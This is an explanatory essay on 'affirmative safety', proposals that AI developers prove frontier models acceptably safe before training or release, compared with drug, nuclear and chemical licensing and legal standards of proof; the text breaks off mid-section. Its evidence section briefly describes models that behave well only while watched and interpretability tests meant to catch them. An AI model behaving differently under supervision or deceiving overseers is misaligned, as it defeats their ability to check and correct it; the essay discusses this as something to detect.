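# Affirmative safety: placing the burden of proof on AI developers

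## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on developers?

Affirmative safety is a proposal to require companies to present positive evidence that the risks of a high-risk AI system are acceptably low before they train, use or release it. Under the alternative, a company may proceed until someone else, such as a regulator or an outside tester, shows that the system is dangerous. Advocates borrow the idea from industries like pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where an applicant has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug or run a reactor. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail how such a rule could work for AI.

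The proposal mostly concerns frontier models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes these as highly capable foundation models at the cutting edge of the technology, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Software that only looks for tumours on medical scans is not a frontier model, however well it does this.

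A developer would normally make its argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) says a safety case should make falsifiable claims, identify the hazards and the measures against them, and show that the system will not cross certain red lines. Because the case applies only to the stated setting, one written for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, behind its filters, does not cover the same model once anyone can download and modify it.

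The developer has to present the safety case before passing a gate, a point in development where work must stop until a condition is met. A gate can come before a training run, before the company's own staff start using the model, or before release to outsiders.

"Burden of proof" is a legal term for two duties that are easily confused. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, a library page that quotes Black's Law Dictionary, separates the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion. The first requires a party to present enough evidence for a reasonable judge or jury to find in its favour. The second determines who loses if the answer is still unclear after both sides have made their case. The US Supreme Court had to decide who bore the burden of persuasion in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about parents who thought a school's special education programme was inadequate.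 The statute did not assign the burden. According to the excerpt in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005), the Court started from the default rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, so the burden fell on the parents.

A separate standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be for the party with the burden to meet it. Civil courts commonly require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

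Affirmative safety puts both duties on the developer. A law that requires a company to test its model and file the results, but allows release whatever the results, imposes only the duty to produce evidence.

### One ambiguous result under two rules

Suppose a developer wants to release a finished model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Outside testers ask it 200 questions over three weeks. It refuses or answers poorly 188 times, and gives partial instructions the other 12 times. Some biologists who read these instructions call them textbook material, while others think two of the answers would save a novice months of work. The testers had no chance to retrain the model to stop refusing, which a determined user might be able to do.

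The burden of proof determines what happens to a model when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. If the law permits release unless the regulator proves danger, the developer can release the model, because twelve disputed answers don't prove that it is dangerous. If the law forbids release unless the developer shows safety, the same twelve answers leave the question open, and the developer must hold the model back. It can then run the missing retraining test, strengthen its filters, or ask for permission to release to a narrower group.

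Both rules would have led to the same decision if the results had been clear. But results that clearly favour the developer are hard to get, so the choice of default often matters. Bengio and colleagues point out that current evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that failed in the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training, so even 200 refusals out of 200 would have left some doubt.

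The burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from testing. If a system is allowed unless someone proves it dangerous, a cursory test benefits the developer because it will seldom find such proof. If the developer must first show that the system is safe, a cursory test won't be enough to get permission. Raman and colleagues expect a regime with explicit risk thresholds to encourage more rigorous evaluation for roughly this reason.

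Shifting the burden of proof has less effect than it seems to if the standard of proof stays low. Suppose an expert panel reads the disputed results and estimates a 20% chance that the model is unacceptably dangerous. If each side need only show that its claim is more likely true than not, the model is released whoever bears the burden, because the regulator cannot establish danger at 20% and the developer can establish safety at 80%. If the standard is 95%, neither side can meet it, so the model is released when the regulator bears the burden and withheld when the developer does. Where the standard ought to be set depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one. Even with a low standard, the shift matters when the panel cannot arrive at any estimate, which may happen quite often with a novel technology.

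### From a forum post to a regulatory proposal

*Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), a short forum post from April 2023, presents an early version of the idea in AI policy. Tests for dangerous capabilities were then among the most discussed ideas in AI governance, and Akash had heard people suggest that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, a testing group, found nothing wrong with it. Akash objected that this treated a failure to find danger as a finding of safety. The post proposed that developers provide evidence of safety and that a government or government-approved body review it. Akash admitted that nobody yet had a concrete account of what evidence would be sufficient. The post covered only existing models, not whether companies should need permission to start training.

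*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) would apply the burden of proof earlier, before a system is built. It sorts AI projects by the amount of computation used in training. Projects below a "danger threshold" face no new restrictions. Above a higher threshold, initially 10^24 arithmetic operations, only a single international institution may build systems. In the middle tier, which Miotti calls "gating critical experiments", a company may proceed only if it convinces a regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, prepared the paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the 2025 date is that of the current copy. Wasil and colleagues cite it as joint work by Miotti and Wasil.

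His main target was the responsible scaling policy, a voluntary document in which a company says which safeguards it will adopt once its models reach certain capabilities. He argued that such policies presume building larger models is safe until auditors find a dangerous capability that already exists. That fairly describes what triggers the safeguards, but it is a bit too sweeping as a description of the policies as a whole. Anthropic's 2023 version promised not to develop models above a certain danger level until the company's security was good enough to stop most thieves from stealing them. Wasil and colleagues cite this promise as an example of the principle they want, though no one outside the company had the power to enforce it.

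*Taking control* suggests that a developer might have to show, for example, that breaking through a model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000, or that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti adds that in practice AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

The idea gained academic backing at about the same time. Bengio and colleagues, a group of 25 that included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, circulated their paper in October 2023 and published it in *Science* the following May. They wanted developers to carry the burden of showing that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, instead of powerful future models being assumed "safe unless proven unsafe". Governments would set the limits, employ experts and outside auditors to check the safety cases, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if their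 claims later proved false. They also thought the rule was politically feasible among people who disagree about how far AI will advance. A weak model is easier to show safe than a strong one, so the rule demands little of developers if progress stalls.

### What developers would have to supply

Wasil and colleagues propose that the regulator name the categories of risk that matter to society and set an acceptable level for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities stay below every one of those levels. Their example thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

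Wasil and colleagues say twice that these numbers are illustrative, and a regulator could not adopt them as they stand. They do not specify whether 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, each company or each year, which would make a large difference if ten companies each released several models a year. The more durable part of their proposal is that a regulator would set the acceptable level of risk and judge whether the developer had met it. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already told companies that development should stop where risks are unacceptable, but it is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is too much.

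They then sorted the evidence a developer might bring. Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does. It is stronger when testers use more inputs, vary them more, and actively try to make the model misbehave. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice gives feedback while the model learns a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or learned to produce mistakes that the novice would take for correct answers. The experiment is meant to imitate a future in which models are more capable than the people supervising them.

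A model could behave well only while it believes someone is watching, so cognitive evidence comes from the model's internal workings. The paper describes a test in which developers receive, say, 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, though an unknown number follow instructions only under supervision. The developers must identify these models using only tools for reading their internal states. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this kind of research had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

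Developmental evidence concerns the training process. The authors hoped for methods with mathematical guarantees, so that a developer could show in advance that any model built with them would have certain properties. They treated this mainly as a research programme, and found few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier systems.

The fourth kind, operational evidence, covers whether a company can protect its models from theft, how its staff and managers respond to safety concerns, and how fast it could shut a system down. This is the most conventional of the four. The International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses the safety culture of nuclear facilities through site visits, interviews and staff surveys, and an inspector could do much the same at an AI company now. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so good operational evidence cannot replace the other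 three kinds.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The same default reappeared much more bluntly in October 2025, in a public statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The organiser, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000. The full text, in the institute's press release (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026), calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and firm public support for building it.

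Russell, who signed the statement, said in the release that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He is right that it follows the logic of affirmative safety, since superintelligence would be prohibited until someone showed it was safe. But the statement includes no regulator, threshold or applicant. A company could not satisfy it by filing an excellent safety case, because the scientific community at large would be judging a whole class of technology. Safety evidence alone also would not meet the second condition, public support. The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans agreed superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control. The poll deserves some caution because the institute organised the campaign, and we can infer little from it about support for a licensing office that reviews one model at a time.

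### Why the developer, and whether "proof" is the right word

The case for shifting the burden of proof starts from developers' greater knowledge of their own systems. They have the model, the training records and the people who built it. Akash expected outside auditors to have less money, expertise and access, and Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could build the necessary skill quickly. Courts reason similarly when they decline to make a litigant prove facts that only the opponent can know.

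This is a strong reason to make developers produce the evidence. It is a weaker reason to make them lose when the evidence is inconclusive, since a regulator could in principle compel them to hand over everything and still have the burden of proving danger. A somewhat stronger reason for that is that the developer collects the profit from going ahead while, as Bengio and colleagues put it, society deals with the consequences, so it seems fair that unresolved doubt should count against the developer.

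The main argument, though, is that some harms cannot be undone. If a wrongful approval could end in permanent loss of human control, and a wrongful refusal would mean some years of delay, then doubt should count against approval. Critics reply that this assumes the danger it is supposed to establish, and that the same rule would have stifled many earlier inventions. They could add that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. Wasil and colleagues drew an answer to that last point from Richard Feynman's remarks on the *Challenger* space shuttle. Engineers had seen erosion in the rocket seals on earlier flights that landed safely, but Feynman thought the safe landings did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless the engineers completely understood the cause of the erosion. This answer seems right for models that are more capable than their predecessors and whose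 workings nobody understands well, but it is much weaker for a modest update to a model that has been widely used for a year.

Early on, one reader of Akash's post also objected to the proposal's wording. The reader agreed with the norm but preferred "burden of evidence", arguing that safety cannot be proved conclusively. (Another took the demand for proof to be a ban on AI development under a different name.) The legal sense of "proof" partly answers the first objection, because a court can find a claim proved without being certain of it. "Burden of evidence" also has a drawback. The reader who suggested it supposed that, in practice, a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into attacking its own model and had found no problems. If such a report were always enough, the developer would have produced evidence without having to persuade anyone, and a failure to find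 danger would again be treated as showing that the model is safe.

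## How do other industries make applicants prove safety?

Advocates of affirmative safety often point to drugs and nuclear power. Chemicals are a less favorable example for them but a more informative one, because comparing the US with the European Union gives some evidence of what shifting the burden of proof does. For decades the US left its regulator to prove that a chemical was dangerous, while in 2007 the European Union began requiring companies to supply safety data first.

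### Drugs

A 1906 law let American companies sell a dangerous drug as long as they labelled it properly and it met published standards for its ingredients. In 1937 one company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, opens with the 1937 poisonings and suggests that AI may be at a similar point.

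The agency had about two months to object. If it didn't, the application would in theory take effect automatically, according to a history by the FDA. The company therefore had to supply evidence, but a backlog or a reviewer reluctant to object worked in its favour. This was a real risk because the agency employed only a handful of medical officers, and FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* reports 13,000 applications by 1962.

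In 1960 one of the newest of those officers, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. The 1938 law allowed the agency to refuse a drug if the tests did not show it was safe, so Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* overstates her difficulty when it says she had to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it. Her more pressing problem was the time limit on her review. She kept demanding better evidence, under what FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* calls constant pressure from the company, and about a year later researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It turned out to have harmed thousands of babies.

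Thalidomide never went on sale in the US, but it still caused 17 abnormal births there, partly because companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing. The FDA historian John Swann, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*, says the 1938 law did not explain in any detail how anyone should oversee that testing.

After the U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company could no longer sell a new drug without FDA approval, even if the agency missed its 180-day deadline to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. The FDA had to refuse approval if the tests did not show the drug was safe, or if it had too little information to tell. For the first time, companies also had to show that a new drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For drugs already on the market, Congress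 treated existing applications as approved and gave companies at least two years to produce evidence that the drugs were effective, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in a 1973 case about pills made from fruit skins.

The effect of the new default alone is hard to measure. The FDA approved 68 applications for every 100 it received between 1957 and 1961, and 45 for every 100 between 1963 and 1967, according to its yearly figures. But approvals had already been falling for several years before the law passed, and the new requirement to show effectiveness must account for some of the later drop.

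Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure. It tests the compound on animals, then files an investigational new drug application to seek permission to test the pill on people. The Congressional Research Service (2012) describes this step as requiring FDA approval, but the company may begin 30 days after filing unless the agency puts the trial on hold, so the agency still has to act to stop it. Phase I gives the pill to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find tolerable doses and side effects. Phase II tries it on perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in a much larger group. The company normally discusses with the FDA beforehand what the phase III trials should measure, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

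If the results are good, the company files a new drug application. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2016) requires this to contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety, so the company cannot send only the flattering ones. FDA reviewers then have six to ten months to examine the data, and inspectors can check the company's records. If they are satisfied, the agency approves this pill, for high blood pressure, at the doses on the label. (Faster routes exist for some serious diseases.)

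The burden of proof stays with the company after approval. It must keep reporting what happens to patients, and under the 1962 law the FDA must withdraw approval if new evidence means the drug is no longer shown to be safe, even if the agency cannot prove that the drug is dangerous.

### Nuclear power

An American power company that wants to build a reactor has traditionally needed two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one to build the plant and one to run it. To get the construction permit, the company files a preliminary safety analysis report. The report describes the reactor's design and the site, including its neighbours and the risk of earthquakes and floods, and analyses what would happen in accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. The company also files an environmental report and evidence that it can pay for the project.

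The design does not have to be finished. The commission can issue the permit while safety questions remain open, provided the company has identified them and has a research programme reasonably likely to answer them before construction ends. The commission must also find reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the company can build and operate the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

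As the plant nears completion, the company files a final safety analysis report covering the plant as built, its operating limits, staff training and emergency plans. By then, government inspectors have been checking the construction for years. The company may not run the finished plant until the commission issues an operating licence. To issue one, the commission must find that the company has substantially completed the plant as promised, that it has the skill and money to run it, and that there is reasonable assurance it can do so without endangering the public.

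Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined licence instead. The commission then sets a list of inspections and tests in advance, with a pass mark for each, and must find that the plant has met them all before the company starts it up. This protects the company from new demands after it has spent billions of dollars, but it only works if the regulator knows years ahead which tests matter. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules, so some of these details may change.)

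Wasil and colleagues cite the requirement that a nuclear reactor design keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats this figure as a goal that guides its reviews, while the law sets the much vaguer standard of "adequate protection" of the public. Still, engineers can calculate the frequency of core damage. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 30 years, and its backup generators fail to start on one such occasion in 1,000. This sequence would occur about once in 30,000 years. Engineers do this calculation for every sequence they can think of that could damage the core, then add up the results. The total can be badly wrong when one event causes several failures at once, as when the 2011 tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima.

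### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 took nearly the opposite approach from drug law. Companies could go on making the roughly 62,000 chemicals then in use without testing them. For a new chemical, they had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before production, but they did not have to supply a standard set of safety tests and could go ahead if the agency did not act. The EPA could order tests, but generally only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, so it often needed evidence of danger before it could require testing. Rothschild (2024) writes that companies have never tested the vast majority of these chemicals for safety.

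Asbestos should have been an easy case for the EPA. The agency began work on it in 1979, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. The EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989, the agency issued a rule banning most asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future.

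Companies sued, and two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos was toxic but held that the EPA had not shown a ban was the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, as the Act required. Before banning anything, the agency had to consider milder options, such as warning labels and workplace controls, and show that none would be enough. It had only compared a full ban with no further regulation.

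The judges also criticised the agency for ignoring what people would use instead of asbestos. A study commissioned by the EPA left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be as safe, and plastic pipes also involve a known carcinogen. By the agency's figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43–76 million for each life saved.

A smaller passage in the ruling concerns the burden of proof. The EPA had offered waivers for products that had no good substitute, and argued that companies which received them could carry on as before. The court disagreed, because each company would first have to convince the EPA that it deserved a waiver.

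Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation. The court was right about the brakes, since a ban is harmful if it causes more deaths on the road than it prevents in the workshop. The figures for cost per life saved are less convincing, because the EPA had counted only the lives saved in the first 13 years. Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so the true benefit was probably larger. The court also criticised this short period, but the remaining uncertainty about the benefits counted against the agency.

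The ban on new uses of asbestos survived, as EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* explains, but most existing uses stayed legal. Rothschild reports that after the ruling the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the Act, and that people long thought the law had no practical force.

In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to remove the requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" regulation. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, though it still considers cost when deciding how to regulate the chemical. For new chemicals, Congress made much the same change as it had for drugs in 1962. A company must now wait for the EPA to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and the agency must impose restrictions if it has too little information to decide. For chemicals already in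 use, the EPA still has to show that the risk is unreasonable, but in March 2024 it banned chrysotile asbestos, the last type that American companies were importing.

I don't think the asbestos case proves that the burden must move, though some people cite it as proof. In 1991, the EPA had to show that asbestos was dangerous, that no milder measure would do, and that the cost was reasonable in the court's view. After Congress lowered that standard, the agency managed a ban while still bearing the burden of proof. But this took eight years, even though everyone knew asbestos was dangerous. A regulator with the same burden would struggle far more with a product that few outsiders had studied.

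The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, has a rule called "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its properties. Larger tonnages require more tests, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess the substance's safety. The company cannot sell the substance in the EU without registering it.

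Registration is much weaker than drug approval. The agency checks that each file is complete but studies only a fraction of them closely, and it does not certify that a registered substance is safe. REACH therefore requires companies to produce evidence, but not to persuade the agency that their substances are safe. Companies bear that burden of persuasion only for certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. To keep using one of these, a company must apply for authorisation and show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. European authorities must still show that other chemicals pose an unacceptable risk before restricting them.

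Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH, so making data a condition of sale does seem to produce data. The quality is uneven, and the agency's checks have repeatedly found files missing important information. It is much harder to tell whether Europeans are healthier as a result, because many of the diseases in question take decades to develop and have other causes. The comparison supports making AI developers test their models and share the results. It provides less evidence on whether a regulator should also have to approve each model.

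### What carries over to AI?

*Certified Safe* is optimistic about applying this kind of approval to frontier models. Developers already design, train, test and release models in roughly that order, much as a manufacturer designs an airliner, builds a prototype and tests it before selling copies. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would not face thousands of applications. Approval would also give companies a reason to share safety information that they now keep to themselves. The paper draws mostly on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft designs, and points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That record also reflects decades of accident investigations, pilot training and better engines, so we cannot credit all of it to design approval.

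Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that simply copying it would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, risks can spread from one place to another, and many different parties help build and use a system.

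The product that needs approval is harder to define for AI than for drugs. A pill's active ingredient stays the same after approval, and a company that wants to change it must go back to the regulator, but an AI developer may retrain a model, change its instructions or connect it to new tools several times a year. *Certified Safe* proposes approving the model itself, not the products that companies build with it. This gives the regulator something definite to examine, but a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once someone lets it run software on its own. The paper also warns that a company could get approval for one model and deploy another.

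These problems look manageable for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The regulator could approve only one version with one set of tools and require a new application for any substantial change, much as nuclear operators must seek approval before making certain changes to a plant. The regulator would have little control over a model that anyone can download and retrain.

General-purpose models also lack the defined use that makes a drug trial possible. The makers of our blood pressure pill know which patients to recruit and which doses to test. A frontier model may be asked to write a wedding speech or help a chemist, and no trial could cover everything people will ask of it. Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but a doctor still has to decide whether each patient should take it. Most of the harm from a bad prescription also falls on the person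 who takes the drug, while a model's user can harm people who have never used the model.

Nuclear licensing suggests a better approach to this problem. The commission examines whether a plant's defences would prevent a limited set of terrible outcomes, chiefly the release of radiation, and ignores what people do with the electricity. An AI regulator could likewise ignore most uses and require evidence about a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues proposed roughly this approach.

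Regulators would still have to decide what to measure. A drug trial can count strokes in two groups of patients. When drug regulators accept an indirect measure instead, such as blood pressure, they often have earlier studies that link it to strokes and deaths. AI testers can count how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but they cannot run a trial to see whether its release leads to a pandemic, and they have no past catastrophes they could use to check whether refusals in a test predict safety in actual use. *Certified Safe* describes the challenges of demonstrating safety as perhaps the most troubling of all, because a regulator would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each one. I agree, and I think the comparison with drugs is weakest here.

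Reactor engineers know enough about how pipes crack and pumps fail to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Nobody has that kind of understanding of why a large model behaves badly. If a single prompt could defeat two safety filters, multiplying their failure rates, as one might for backup generators, would not give a reliable estimate of the chance that both fail.

Older industries also lacked a mature science when their licensing began. Congress required evidence of drug safety in 1938, ten years before the British streptomycin trial that historians usually treat as the first modern randomised trial. American regulators licensed reactors for well over a decade before a major study in 1975 estimated the chance of a core meltdown. Until then they relied on wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and sites away from large cities. Ignorance about how AI models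 fail is therefore a poor reason to abandon the requirement for permission, though regulators should respond to it by insisting on wide margins and distrusting any application that gives a precise probability of disaster.

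## How strong must the proof be?

A law that puts the burden of proof on developers must also specify how safe a system has to be and how confident the regulator must be that it meets that level of safety. The two requirements can vary separately. A regulator could demand 99% confidence that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000, or only 60% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000. The table lists eight standards, roughly from weak to strong.

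| Standard | What the developer must show | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | It took the precautions a sensible developer would take | Conduct |
| Substantial evidence | A reasonable person could accept the claim on this evidence | Confidence |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Confidence |
| Reasonable assurance | The claim deserves high but not absolute confidence | Confidence |
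| Adequate protection | The remaining risk to the public is acceptable | Outcome |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Cutting the risk further would cost far more than it is worth | Mostly conduct |
| Numerical limit on risk | The chance of a stated harm is below a stated figure | Outcome |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about the claim remains | Confidence |

The order is only rough because the standards apply to different things. A numerical limit of 1 in 10 would be weaker than most of the other standards. A developer could prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had taken reasonable care without showing that its model was safe.

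Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence. Suppose a developer hires respected testers, fixes every problem they find, and releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon anyway. If no sensible developer would have done more, it has met the standard. This seems fair when a court is deciding whom to blame, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know about the model itself. (California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, started with reasonable assurance and ended up with reasonable care.)

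"Substantial evidence" has two meanings in American law. When courts review an agency's findings, it means only that a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion. In drug law, it means the well-controlled trials a company needs to show that its drug works, which is a much more demanding standard. Legislators who used the phrase in an AI law would need to specify which meaning they intended.

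"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. It requires a company to adopt any safeguard that is worth its cost, even when the system is already fairly safe. But on its own it would allow a very dangerous system if nobody had an affordable way to make it safer. British regulators therefore normally combine it with an upper limit on risk.

### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

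American nuclear law combines a standard of confidence with a standard of safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to find that a plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but does not define the phrase. The regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Commission, added the standard of confidence, "reasonable assurance", in its own regulations.

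The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reading in 1961, after three unions challenged a permit to build an experimental reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. It held that the commission could ask for less assurance before construction than before operation. The unions feared that the commission would be reluctant to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent a fortune on the plant. The Court replied that the commission had no authority to consider that money. (The company later got permission to run the reactor, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though without a significant release of radiation.)

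Later challengers asked the courts to read "assurance" more strictly. One group, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, wanted the commission to shut down reactors because its rules did not guarantee that their emergency cooling would work. The commission answered that it did not claim assurance "as an absolute", and the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, let the reactors keep running.

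The same court, the D.C. Circuit, came closest to saying how much confidence is enough in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), a case about a geological fault that builders had found under a planned nuclear plant in Virginia. A citizens' group argued that the power company had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fault was inactive, but the court disagreed. The commission's licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", which sounds weaker than high confidence, but the judges did not need to decide whether the board was right. If the fault had moved, it would have damaged a layer of soft, weathered rock above it, and geologists found no damage. They dated the rock to more than 500,000 years ago, and the court thought this evidence would have met even the citizens' group's standard.

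The geologists knew what to look for because the commission had written a specific test. It treated a fault as dangerous if, for example, it had moved at least once in the past 35,000 years. Nuclear licensing relies heavily on detailed rules like this. In *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission could normally infer reasonable assurance from a plant's compliance with its regulations, which left opponents to show that the plant posed a special risk. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but was uneasy about treating compliance as sufficient. His worry would be much more serious for frontier AI, where no regulator has decades of detailed rules. An AI law that copied only the words "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" would lack the detailed rules that do most to make that standard usable.

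The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when deciding what counts as adequate protection. In 1985 the commission adopted a rule for ordering safety improvements at existing plants, under which the benefits generally had to justify the costs. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) because the rule let cost influence the definition of adequate protection. The court said the commission must first require whatever adequate protection takes, regardless of expense. It may weigh costs only when ordering improvements beyond that. The judges added that adequate protection almost certainly would not mean "zero risk".

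They also endorsed a 1973 decision in which the regulator had refused to weigh a plant's usefulness against its danger, reasoning that a plant is "no safer because it is needed". In the Citizens for Safe Power case, however, the regulator had weighed the need for electricity against the plant's small remaining radiation risk as part of a separate environmental review.

### Why adequate protection is not a number

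When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, went back to court seeking "objective criteria" to separate the improvements needed for adequate protection from optional extras. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule even though it lacked such criteria. A year later, the commission decided that it did not need a general definition of adequate protection, according to a paper by the NRC (1999).

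The NRC has had numerical safety goals since 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, this allows a plant to add an annual risk of 5 in 10 million. Wasil and colleagues present the 0.1% figure as something plants "must" achieve, but it is only a goal, like the core-damage figure.

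According to the 1999 paper, the legal standard is adequate protection, and if a plant does not provide it, the NRC must require improvements whatever they cost. If a plant provides adequate protection but does not meet the goals, the NRC considers improvements that are worth their cost. A plant can therefore miss the goals and still be legally safe enough to run. Once a plant meets the goals, further requirements are not justified. The paper also suggested a compromise, a "zone of presumptive adequate protection" that could have numerical boundaries.

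### A rule for approving a system

A simple calculation connects the standard of proof to the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. If the regulator approves it and it is dangerous, society loses L. If it is safe, society gains B. Refusing it brings neither the loss nor the gain. The expected value of approval is then

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when p is below B/(B + L), so the regulator should approve the system below that threshold and refuse it above.

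Suppose B is $10 billion and L is $1 trillion. The threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the developer has to convince the regulator that the system is about 99% likely to be safe. At a 0.5% chance of danger, approval has an expected gain of about $5 billion. At 2%, it has an expected loss of about $10 billion.

Under the formula, the ordinary civil standard makes sense when a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal are equally bad. The threshold is then 50%, and the regulator should approve any system that is more likely safe than not. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure. In the example above, a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the regulator needs to be more confident than Blackstone's jury.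 "Beyond reasonable doubt" isn't obviously too strict in that case, though it may sound absurd as a standard for a commercial product.

B and L have to include everyone's gains and losses. A company that counted only its own would accept a higher risk. If it expected to earn $2 billion from the model and could lose at most the $20 billion the company is worth, it would release the model at any risk below about 9%.

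Unlike the nuclear rule, this rule lets benefits affect how much risk is acceptable. In the example, raising B to $100 billion would raise the threshold from 1% to 9%. That is reasonable if the regulator can estimate the benefit, but it gives every applicant a reason to exaggerate it. Nuclear law removes this incentive by leaving benefits out of the safety decision, but the regulator then has no formula for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

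#### If waiting brings new evidence

So far the regulator has had to choose between approving a system now and never approving it, but usually it can also ask for more tests. Suppose a six-month test would catch nine out of ten dangerous systems and never fail a safe one, but the delay would cost $500 million of the $10 billion benefit.

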